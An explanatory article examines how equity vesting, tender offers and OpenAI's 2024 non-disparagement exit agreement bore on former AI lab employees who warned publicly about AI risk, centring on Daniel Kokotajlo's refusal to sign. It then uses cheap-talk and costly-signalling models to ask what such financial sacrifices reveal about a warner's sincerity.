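# Former AI Lab Employees Who Lost or Made Money by Warning, and How Far That Bears on Their Credibility

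## How AI companies pay their staff, and what leaving can cost

Since 2024, several people who worked at the leading AI companies have warned publicly that the technology those companies are building could cause a catastrophe, and some have warned of human extinction. Here, an "insider warning" means a public statement of danger by someone who works or has worked at the company concerned.

Several of these people lost or risked money by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) in April 2024, put his shares at risk by refusing to sign an exit agreement. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff speak about risks. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in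 September 2026, before any of his shares there had vested. Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, appears to have profited. After OpenAI fired him in 2024, he published a long essay on where AI was heading and built a large investment fund on the forecast.

The money a warner lost or made could bear on their sincerity (whether they believe the warning) or on the warning's accuracy (whether it is true). These are separate questions, since people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs and got rich on correct ones. Judging either starts with knowing how AI companies pay their staff and what leaving can cost.

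### Shares that take years to earn

AI companies pay their researchers partly in salary and partly in equity, a share in the company's value. OpenAI long granted this equity as "profit participation units", which gave the holder a claim on future profits. OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a total of $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is about $44 million per employee, though the average is a poor guide to what a recent hire holds.

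Employees earn their equity grant gradually, a process called vesting. They own what has vested and forfeit the rest if they leave. Most startups also set a vesting cliff, a date before which an employee who leaves gets no equity. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual terms as four years of vesting with a cliff at one year, when the first 25% vests at once.

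A private company's shares do not trade on an exchange, so employees often cannot sell even vested shares until there is a tender offer, an organised sale to investors. Late in 2024 OpenAI arranged one with the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, which offered $210 a share and planned to buy up to $1.6 billion worth. Fortune (2024) reported that about 400 current and former employees could take part, and that they could sell only stock units issued more than two years earlier. For a 2025 sale, sellers needed at least two years' service, according to Fortune (2025).

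Suppose a company hires an engineer and grants her equity worth $960,000 on the usual terms, and the share price stays flat until she leaves. After the cliff, the rest of the grant vests in equal monthly installments, so each month of service is worth $20,000.

- **She leaves after 11 months, before the cliff.** She gets nothing. One more month would have brought her $240,000.
- **She leaves after 18 months.** She keeps $360,000 in vested shares and loses the other $600,000. She has no cash from any of it, and if the company's valuation later halves, her shares are worth $180,000.
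- **She leaves after 30 months, having just sold half her vested shares in a tender offer.** She had earned $600,000, so she walks away with $300,000 in cash (before tax) and $300,000 in shares. She loses $360,000 that had not vested. If the valuation halves now, it costs her $150,000.

A forfeiture is what an employee gives up by leaving, or money she loses by refusing to sign something. Her remaining stake is what she still holds afterwards. An employee can forfeit a lot and still have a large remaining stake.

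Former staff also sometimes keep a stake because they cannot sell it. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not legally sell until OpenAI had gone public and a further waiting period had passed. He thought the leading AI companies were overvalued and was publicly advising former colleagues to sell if they could. For years, former OpenAI staff could not donate their shares to charity either. OpenAI has since reversed that policy for eligible shares, according to a summary of reporting by Field, in *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*. So when a warner owns shares in an AI company, it is worth asking whether they could have sold or donated them.

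Companies set the cliff themselves, and OpenAI changed its own twice in 2025. In April it cut the wait for new hires from twelve months to six, and in December it told staff that it was ending the wait altogether. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The worry was that people would play safe for fear of losing their jobs before their first shares arrived. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reportedly made a similar change that summer. Walker reads OpenAI's move as a product of competition for researchers, and infers that the company sees missing a good hire as a bigger risk than having someone leave after six months with a considerable sum.

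These rules had nothing to do with warnings, but they mean that resigning to give one can cost much more at one company than at another. If the engineer in the example quits on principle after four months, she forfeits everything under either a six-month or a twelve-month cliff, but keeps $80,000 if there is no cliff. Ho's eight months would have earned him no shares under the rule OpenAI applied until April 2025. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, short of its six-month wait.

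### What a leaver may still say

People who leave face two constraints, money and the agreements they have signed. Public discussion often conflates two quite different promises under the label "NDA".

A **confidentiality agreement** is a promise not to reveal a company's private information. Someone bound only by this may still:

- say that she resigned because she had lost trust in the company's leaders;
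- call the company reckless, arguing from published material;
- give her own opinion of how dangerous the technology is.

She may not disclose unpublished test results, internal plans or incidents that the company has kept quiet.

A **non-disparagement agreement** is a promise not to criticise the company, even with public facts or opinions. Someone bound only by this may still:

- praise the company, or describe its work neutrally;
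- discuss the dangers of AI in general, provided that she does not run the company down in the process.

She may not repeat a damaging story from that morning's newspaper with an approving comment.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post that tracks which former employees are free of the company's non-disparagement terms, reproduces the wording of the clause. Leavers agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. Defamation ordinarily requires a false statement, but the clause lists "disparaging" separately, so on a plain reading it also covers true criticism.

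Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from ever criticizing the company, and that those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI dropped the policy in May 2024 and said, in a statement published by Quartz, that it had never taken vested equity from anyone.

Former employees freed from non-disparagement clauses are still bound by confidentiality agreements, and the open letter of June 2024 is largely about those agreements. Its signatories complained that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies themselves. Kokotajlo signed nothing when he left, but was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. A former employee who has kept the right to criticise can tell the public what she concluded, but often not what she saw, so outsiders have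 to decide how far to trust her conclusion without the evidence. That is a large part of why they look instead at what she stood to gain or lose financially.

### The suspicion of hype

Critics have a more hostile reason for looking at pay. They argue that talk of catastrophe is the AI industry's best advertising, because investors who hear that a technology might end the world conclude that it is powerful and worth owning. On this account, warnings raise the company's valuation, which benefits the employees who spread them because they own part of the company.

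The usual reply is that a company's valuation affects a former employee financially only if she still holds shares. Coxon gave this reply when he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He did still hold equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Mills pointed out that other researchers who had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

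The reply works against the simplest suspicion, that the warner has a financial interest through shares in the company they left. It works less well against suspicions about other interests. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owned no equity in the company as of February 2026 and was worth $3.1 billion, partly through investments in other firms. Few people would say he has no stake in how AI is received. A former employee may likewise have a new business, a fund or a reputation that does better when people are alarmed.

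It is also unclear whether former employees who still hold shares gain or lose money by warning about extinction. Such warnings could raise the shares' value by attracting investors, or lower it by bringing regulation or a halt to development. Ho's case is clearer because his warning was about price. He told people that the shares were overvalued while a huge part of his own wealth was in them, though he was also starting a company to sell training data to the AI labs.

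### The main cases side by side

Most of the figures for Aschenbrenner come from his own account. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI fired him just before his vesting cliff, that it offered him the equity anyway if he would sign, and that he declined. He valued the equity at close to a million dollars. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information, a charge he denied. His fund stood at $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…*.

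| Who | Date | Employer | Manner of leaving | Money at stake | Remaining stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | OpenAI | Resigned; refused to sign the exit agreement | Vested equity, about $2 million | Still had the vested equity in May 2024; present holding unknown |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Spring 2024 | OpenAI | Fired; disputes the grounds | Close to $1 million in equity, on offer if he signed; he declined | Runs an investment fund ($1.5 billion in October 2025); his own share of it unknown |
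| The 13 signatories of the "right to warn" letter (including Kokotajlo) | June 2024 | OpenAI (11), Google DeepMind (2) | 8 had left, 5 were still employed | Unknown for the group | Unknown for the group |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic; earlier OpenAI | Resigned after four months | All his Anthropic equity, two months short of vesting; value unknown | OpenAI equity; value unknown |

The people in the table are hard to divide into those who lost money and those who made it. Kokotajlo is the best-known example of sacrifice, but he eventually kept his vested shares, though he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign. Aschenbrenner is the best-known example of profit, but he turned down about half as much as Kokotajlo had put at risk. By then he no longer had a job to give up, so he stood to lose only the money that depended on signing. Coxon gave up both a job and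 shares, but there is no public figure for the shares, and Anthropic's average of $44 million would be a poor estimate of the grant of someone four months into the job.

The money columns are nearly blank for the letter's signatories. Five of them still worked for the companies when they signed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used his own name, while four OpenAI employees signed anonymously and could lose their jobs and any equity they had yet to earn if the company identified them.

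## OpenAI's exit agreement and Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign it

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had to choose between keeping the equity they had already earned and keeping the right to criticise the company. Those who signed OpenAI's exit agreement also promised not to mention it, so hardly anyone outside the company knew it existed. Kelsey Piper exposed it in two reports for Vox. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) appeared on May 17. The second report, published on May 22, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and is the source of most of what outsiders know about the agreement.

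### How the agreement worked

1. OpenAI's equity paperwork made vested units conditional on the leaver signing a "general release" within 60 days. A general release is ordinarily a waiver of legal claims, such as a claim for unpaid wages. Even an employee who had read the paperwork closely would have expected to sign a waiver and nothing more.
2. The document that OpenAI actually sent to leavers was much broader. They had to promise confidentiality, private arbitration of disputes, not to recruit former colleagues, and a loosely defined "noninterference". They also had to promise not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives.
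3. The agreement was itself a secret. A signer who so much as acknowledged that it existed was in breach, as Piper wrote in a passage that Willison reproduced.
4. Leavers had little time. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, although the equity paperwork allowed 60. One employee asked for another week and heard that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".
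5. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity. Signing did not end the threat, because OpenAI could also cancel the units of someone who signed and later broke the agreement.
6. OpenAI had a second threat for people who held out. One former employee declined the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI then changed tactics and told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers.

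Employers often ask people leaving not to disparage them, usually in exchange for severance pay they were not already entitled to. OpenAI instead offered to let departing employees keep vested equity they already owned. Piper said she was surprised to find this set out openly in a termination contract.

Lawyers disagreed about how unusual this was. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment attorney, told Piper that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, a blog post on the affair, reported a milder view from a lawyer who drafts such agreements. The lawyer thought anyone who accepts equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, and would have been surprised if Anthropic did not use one. But the lawyer did not think it fair to stretch a "release of claims" into a secret lifelong ban on criticism, and found the seven-day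 deadline highly unusual, since 21 days is more typical.

Most departing employees signed the agreement, although it is doubtful that a court would have enforced it. A contract generally requires each side to give something, and another lawyer quoted by Mowshowitz thought that an offer not to confiscate the employee's own equity might not qualify. But an employee with a week to decide could hardly find out whether a court would agree. Suppose she had $1.7 million in vested equity and thought OpenAI had only a one-in-five chance of winning. Refusing to sign would still have an expected cost of $340,000, plus legal fees, in exchange for only the right to criticize her former employer.

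### How shares can lose their value without anyone taking them

For an employee of a private company, being shut out of tender offers can be nearly as bad as having her shares cancelled, even though she keeps them.

A former researcher might hold vested units worth $1 million at the price of the last tender offer. If OpenAI lets her into the next one at that price, she can sell them all for $1 million before tax. If OpenAI excludes her, she has few other ways to get money for them. She cannot sell them to a private investor without OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI warns that unapproved transfers may invalidate the equity. The ban also covers "forward" contracts, in which a holder takes money now and promises to hand over the units later. She could wait for dividends, but Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was unlikely to pay any for a long time.

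Her remaining hope is that OpenAI will one day list on a stock exchange, or relent. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of this, expects it to take six years, and wants a return of 15% a year for having her money tied up. If the share price stays flat, her $1 million holding is worth about $216,000 to her today. At a 10% chance, it is worth about $43,000. She might be more optimistic, particularly about the share price, but she cannot spend the money in the meantime.

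OpenAI had reserved other powers over her shares. The incorporation documents of the company that holds employees' equity allowed it to cut the vested holdings of anyone it terminated to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion". It also had absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. Mowshowitz pointed to another clause under which OpenAI claimed a right to buy back shares at "fair market value", which the company officially put at $0. He did not report that OpenAI had ever used this clause.

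A company that controls sales of its equity can therefore truthfully say it has never taken anyone's vested equity, even if some owners cannot get any money for theirs. Piper made this point about the statement Sam Altman released after her first report.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and the company asked him to forecast AI progress. This account of why he left comes mostly from a New York Times story by Kevin Roose, which the NZ Herald reprinted. OpenAI had safety procedures, including a board run jointly with Microsoft that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In Kokotajlo's experience, these procedures rarely slowed anything down. In 2023 he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", meaning it should spend more time and money guarding against AI's risks and less on improving its models. Kokotajlo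 said that Altman claimed to agree, but that little changed.

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, on or before the 18th according to *OpenAI Exodus*, an earlier post by Mowshowitz. In an email to his team, Kokotajlo wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence, and added, "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready."

Kokotajlo declined to sign the exit agreement when he left OpenAI. He was therefore free to call the company reckless, as he did in the New York Times that June, although his original confidentiality obligations still applied.

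Kokotajlo disclosed the size of his sacrifice on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write. In *simeon_c's Shortform*, simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work should pay Kokotajlo back some of what he had lost, partly to encourage others to refuse. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. Another user asked whether this meant the family had kept $15 of every $100 it had owned, or had $100 left after giving up another $85. Kokotajlo said it was the first.

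He later told the New York Times that the vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. If that was 85% of the total, the family had about $2 million with the shares and $300,000 without them. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, a profile from September 2024, put the equity at approximately $2 million, which on the same percentage would leave about $350,000. The figures may differ only because of rounding or the share price each assumed. On either figure, Kokotajlo was risking most of his family's wealth, though they would not have been destitute without the shares, and he told the forum that they were "doing fine".

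Kokotajlo said he refused to sign because he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future. He added that media attention scared him a bit and that he was not yet sure what he would want to say, so he had no particular disclosure or campaign in mind when he refused. He also said he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Another user then asked whether his freedom to speak was worth more than the good he could have done by signing and giving the money away.

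One participant argued that a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably rule a person out of any leadership position in AI safety, especially in policy, where Kokotajlo might well want to work. On that view, signing could also have hurt him professionally, because a researcher who hoped to be an independent voice on AI policy would have been less credible if it later came out that he had secretly promised never to criticise OpenAI. That is a professional reason for refusing as well as an altruistic one, though few people would give up most of their savings for it.

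Kokotajlo was the first person known to have refused to sign and then talked about it. Mowshowitz wrote that everyone had signed until then, which may be an overstatement. OpenAI said that it had never taken vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", which implies that some other people had not signed. The leaked papers also include the case of the former employee who rejected the first version.

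Talking about the agreement mattered because the people who knew it best had signed it, and its secrecy clause barred them from mentioning it. A participant in the forum thread thought it plausible that the discussion of Kokotajlo's equity had prompted Piper's reporting, or at least given her early hints, but had no confirmation from her.

A commenter on *OpenAI Fallout* was less impressed by what the refusal had achieved, arguing that even Kokotajlo could not share much safety-related information and that most of the criticism of OpenAI concerned the exit agreement itself. That was a fair description of the situation in May 2024, which Kokotajlo's confidentiality obligations had made likely.

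### OpenAI's response

Altman replied on May 18, the day after Piper's first report, that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign: "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said that he had not known about it and should have. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI.

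In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the team not catching it sooner.

Piper's second report set these statements against papers that OpenAI's own executives had signed.

| Document | Signatory | Relevant terms |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation documents of the company holding employees' equity, April 10, 2023 | Sam Altman | Vested equity disappears unless the leaver signs a general release within 60 days; OpenAI decides who may sell in tender offers |
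| Separation letter | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | The leaver must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units |
| Exit agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Lifelong ban on criticism and a ban on revealing the agreement, in return for equity already vested |

The first of Altman's two claims, that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, may well be true. Piper found that the company had threatened to do so but described no case in which it had carried out the threat. This is weak reassurance, though, because a company seldom has to act on a threat if nearly everyone gives in to it.

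Altman's second claim, that he had not known about the clauses, is harder to accept. Piper found that all three signatures on the last page of the incorporation documents were his. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he did know. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer. Mowshowitz thought the terms were far too unusual for lawyers to have added without being asked. Another argument was that an executive who knew departing staff were all promising lifelong silence must have wondered what they were getting in return.

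However, chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely, so Altman's signature proves only that he had the chance to know the terms. Some people also argued in his defence that the contracts were so damaging, and so likely to come out eventually, that a shrewd person would never have approved them on purpose. Mowshowitz said he had learned to give such arguments very little weight.

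The question of what Altman knew came up again in April 2025, when twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, the researcher Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices and how far he was involved in them. Markov by then worked at Anthropic, a direct competitor, and his declaration adds an insider's judgement of Altman's honesty more than new documentary evidence. The documents establish that senior executives, including Kwon, put their names to the threat, but they leave some doubt about whether Altman understood what he was signing.

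The dates also count against OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it noticed the problem in February 2024 and began fixing the paperwork in April. But Piper published exit documents dated as late as April 29 that still had the old terms and Lightcap's signature.

### The release of former staff

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI gave up most of what the agreement had secured. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and apologised for not changing the language sooner. In a memo to former employees, seen by CNBC and quoted by Mowshowitz, the company said it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed. It added that it would not enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms.

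Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had resigned on May 14, soon used the new freedom to criticise OpenAI publicly. A few others confirmed that they had received the memo.

OpenAI did not release people whose non-disparagement promise was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage them. Mowshowitz guessed that this might apply to some prominent former employees, such as Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei. He also doubted that the memo was legally binding, since it stated what OpenAI intended to do and nobody had signed a new contract.

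Above all, the memo did not mention tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. Mowshowitz noted that this wording did not rule out treating people differently based on what they had signed or how loudly they complained. Piper considered the release a huge step forward, but still wanted OpenAI to promise never to exclude anyone from a sale for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

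### What became of Kokotajlo's shares

Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he still had his vested equity. He had accepted a loss that did not in the end occur.

He seems to have believed at the time that he had already lost his equity, writing in the forum thread of "the equity I gave up". But on the 60-day terms in OpenAI's paperwork, it was not yet due to be cancelled. He resigned between April 1 and 18, so if the period ran from his resignation, it would have ended between May 31 and June 17. OpenAI withdrew the threat before then, in the third week of May. By that time he had spent between four and eight weeks expecting to lose most of his family's wealth.

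Retellings often blur whether Kokotajlo actually lost his equity. *OpenAI Exodus*, which Mowshowitz wrote before the reversal, says Kokotajlo gave it up outright, and people still repeat that version. A participant in simeon_c's thread later wrote that Piper's reporting had pushed OpenAI to "give back" the units. If OpenAI's memo was accurate, that is also slightly wrong, because the company had not yet cancelled them.

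Kokotajlo forfeited his unvested equity when he resigned, as anyone who leaves does. The amount is not public, but on the usual four-year schedule, someone who leaves after about two years gives up around half of the original grant. He would have lost that equity even if he had signed everything OpenAI asked him to.

It is not publicly known whether Kokotajlo has sold his vested shares. Keegan's *OpenAI employees are cashing out their shares, dozens making $30 million each* describes a Wall Street Journal report that more than 600 current and former staff sold shares in the October 2025 tender offer. Sellers had to have reached a two-year mark. If that meant two years of service, Kokotajlo may or may not have qualified, since he joined sometime in 2022 and left in April 2024. His earliest units may have been old enough for the SoftBank sale of late 2024. None of this shows that OpenAI invited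 him to sell, or that he accepted.

If Kokotajlo kept the shares, they probably gained value. Vox put OpenAI's valuation at about $80 billion in May 2024, and Fortune put it at $157 billion that December. A holding worth $1.7 million at the first valuation would be worth about $3.3 million at the second, ignoring any new shares issued in between. The best-known financial sacrifice in AI safety may well have left him richer than before, though he did not act in April 2024 as if he expected that.

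Kokotajlo later helped organise the "right to warn" letter and then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that forecasts AI's development and its effects on society. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 that he wrote with several colleagues. In July 2026 the project published a more hopeful sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which calls for slower research and more openness from AI companies.

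The organisation is funded by donations, so its income does not depend on any AI company's share price, but it does need donors who think warnings about AI are important. If Kokotajlo still owns OpenAI shares, he has a personal financial incentive to oppose the slowdown he advocates, because it could easily reduce their value.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They had written to the commission's chair, Gary Gensler, to ask for an investigation.

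This complaint concerned reports to the authorities, whereas Kokotajlo had wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in public. Employers can often pay people not to criticise them, but US securities rules forbid companies from obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible violation to the SEC, even through a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made staff waive their right to government rewards for successful tips and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. If so, the agreements could have been unlawful even where no one's equity was under threat.

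OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. The whistleblowers remained anonymous, so it is not known whether Kokotajlo was one of them.

The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding or penalty. The lack of an announcement is hard to interpret, because the agency normally keeps its investigations confidential and may close one without telling the public. The complaint shows that some insiders thought the agreements were illegal, but it does not establish that they were.

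### What silence was worth as evidence

People judge a company partly by what its former staff say about it. If dozens of researchers leave without complaining, that can be a good sign, but only if they have not given up the right to complain.

As an invented example, suppose each person who leaves a careful company has a 5% chance of having a serious safety concern and voicing it, and each person who leaves a reckless company has a 30% chance. If twenty people leave, all free to speak, the chance that none of them criticises the company is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, at the careful company and 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, at the reckless one. Their silence is therefore about 450 times as likely if the company is careful.

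Now suppose that all twenty have signed a non-disparagement agreement and keep to it. Silence is certain at both companies, so it favours neither. If seventeen have signed and three have not, only the three tell us anything, and their silence favours the careful company by about 2.5 to 1. (These figures treat each leaver as deciding independently. Former colleagues talk to one another and take courage or fright together, so even the silence of twenty free people would be weaker evidence than 450 to 1.)

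Outsiders can make this correction only if they know about the agreements, and OpenAI's secrecy clause kept them from knowing. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had stopped hundreds of former employees from ever criticising it, and most other people, including many current staff, did not realise this. Anyone reassured by the lack of complaints before May 2024 was giving it far too much weight. Praise from former staff also deserved less weight, because signers with mixed views could publish only the favourable ones.

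The agreement may have kept William Saunders quiet. He had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling very powerful AI, and when he resigned in February 2024 and someone asked why, he said "no comment". By June he was telling the New York Times that he had not signed up for an attitude of "Let's put things out into the world and see what happens". He may instead have needed time, or the company of other critics, before speaking. Either way, a person reading his "no comment" in February could not have known whether he had a serious complaint.

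The clause may have mattered most in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" and then reinstated him within days. Mowshowitz thinks the firing might have lasted if former employees had been free to describe their own experiences of Altman. That is conjecture, and the board had other problems, including its refusal to explain the firing in any detail to staff or the public. Still, former staff were among the few people outside the company who could have said whether the charge fit what they had seen of Altman.

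The May 2024 release fixed only some of this. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to find out which former employees were now free to criticize the company, using an idea from internet companies. Some of those companies used to post a notice that they had never received a secret government order for customer data. If such an order came, they could legally remove the notice. Similarly, former employees who are free to criticize OpenAI can say so, and readers can infer that those who never do may still be bound.

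Few people had made such an announcement when the post appeared. Some of the others may still have been under mutual agreements, and others may have disliked publicity or had nothing critical to say. Some who still held OpenAI shares may also have stayed quiet because the company decided who could sell.

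## What giving up money can show about a warning

A warning seems more believable when the person giving it has paid for the right to speak. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The warner gave up a lot of money in order to speak.
2. Someone who did not believe the warning would have kept the money.
3. So the warner is sincere.
4. A sincere insider is probably right.

Kokotajlo expected to lose about $1.7 million, but he kept his vested shares, which makes it harder to say that he gave up money. Still, what a decision reveals about someone depends on what he expected it to cost when he made it. A woman who runs into a burning house is just as brave if the fire turns out to be smaller than she thought.

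He thought he was giving up money for the freedom to criticise OpenAI, not for the chance to make any particular claim. His refusal is therefore good evidence that he had serious doubts about the company, but less direct evidence that he believed any particular forecast he published later.

### Why words alone carry limited weight

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if listeners cannot verify it and the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Confidentiality agreements make insider warnings more like cheap talk, because they stop researchers from publishing internal test results that outsiders could check.

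Cheap talk can still be informative. If the speaker and listener want the same thing in every situation, the speaker has no reason to lie and the listener can believe everything, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explain. If their interests are directly opposed, the listener learns nothing useful. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models the cases in between, where the speaker knows something the listener does not and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. In the model, the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

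For example, suppose a researcher knows how dangerous her company's next model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while the public considers every score equally likely. She is more cautious than the public and wants it to act as if the score were 10 points higher. If the public took her numbers literally, she would add 10 to each. The public would expect this and subtract 10, so she would add more, and soon her exact numbers would mean nothing.

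She can still credibly use two words, "low" for scores below 30 and "high" for scores above it. The public acts on the middle of the range it hears, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If the true score is exactly 30, she wants the public to act on 40, halfway between 15 and 65, so she is indifferent between the two words. At any other score she prefers the honest word. But if she wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even these two words would not be credible, and the public would learn nothing from her.

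Many former employees who warn about AI want more caution than the public does. On this model, listeners can learn from them that the danger is relatively high, but should not take any precise probability of catastrophe they give at face value.

### When a loss separates the sincere from the insincere

Giving up something valuable can convey information that words alone cannot, but only under certain conditions. The classic treatment, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), asks how employers can identify able workers before hiring them. An act that helps them do this is a "costly signal". Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs able workers less than it costs others. If it cost everyone the same and brought everyone the same reward, all applicants would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it. Spence counts psychological costs as well as money.

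In Spence's main example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and more able ones are worth 2. Education does not make anyone more productive. Getting *y* units of education costs a less able worker *y* and a more able one *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education meets a threshold, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else.

- A less able worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y*\*, against 1 without it. He stays away if *y*\* is more than 1.
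- A more able worker ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, against 1 without it. She gets the education if *y*\* is less than 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly.

A sincere and an insincere employee leaving OpenAI with the same shares stood to lose the same amount of money by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, but they differed in how much they valued being able to speak. Refusal distinguishes them only if the loss is greater than what speaking is worth to the insincere employee and smaller than what it is worth to the sincere one.

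Suppose, using invented figures, that criticising the company is worth $300,000 to someone who only wants attention and $3 million to someone who thinks lives depend on it. If refusing to sign costs $100,000, both refuse. If it costs $1.7 million, only the sincere one refuses. If it costs $5 million, both sign, and outsiders cannot tell them apart.

So a person who signs an exit agreement is not necessarily insincere. OpenAI's terms were harsh enough that most people signed, and some of them were presumably very worried. In Spence's example, raising the education requirement within the range that already separates able workers from the others makes able workers worse off and leaves the others unaffected. Similarly, once an exit agreement is harsh enough to deter insincere people from refusing to sign, making it harsher only increases what sincere people lose by refusing, until they sign too.

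An example with invented figures shows how much a refusal to sign an exit agreement could change an outsider's mind. Suppose 2,000 departing employees have voiced alarm about their company's technology, half of them sincerely, and 10% of the sincere ones and 0.5% of the insincere ones refuse to sign. That makes 100 sincere refusers and 5 insincere ones. An outsider should put the chance that a given warner is sincere at 50% before the refusal and at 100 in 105, or about 95%, after it.

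The result depends on sincere people being twenty times as likely as insincere people to refuse. Refusal can still be uncommon among sincere people, and in this example 90% of them sign.

Twenty to one may be too generous, because a person with a grudge might give up money to hurt a former employer without believing that its technology is dangerous. But Kokotajlo says he pressed Altman on safety well before he left, which makes it less likely that he invented the concern afterwards.

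A former employee who gives up money may gain fame and a new career. If Kokotajlo had foreseen the press attention and the nonprofit he went on to found, refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement might have served his interests despite the money he stood to lose.

But he had little reason to count on either in April 2024, when no one who had refused before him had gone public. He could expect some admiration and perhaps better prospects in AI policy, but he probably didn't expect these to be worth $1.7 million.

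The objection is stronger against people who refuse now, because they have seen what happened to Kokotajlo. If fame led 5% of insincere leavers to refuse, and 10% of sincere ones still refused, a refusal would raise the probability that someone was sincere only from 50% to 67%. A fund that reliably repaid warners, as simeon_c suggested for Kokotajlo, would also make refusing weaker evidence of sincerity. More sincere people could afford to speak, but insincere people would also lose less money by refusing.

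A lasting career can also discourage exaggeration. Spence excludes from his analysis people who appear in a market repeatedly, because they have a reason to build a reputation for accurate reporting. A professional forecaster is one of them, and he could lose his audience by being badly wrong. That risk discourages exaggeration most when his forecasts come due within a few years, and much less when they concern the distant future.

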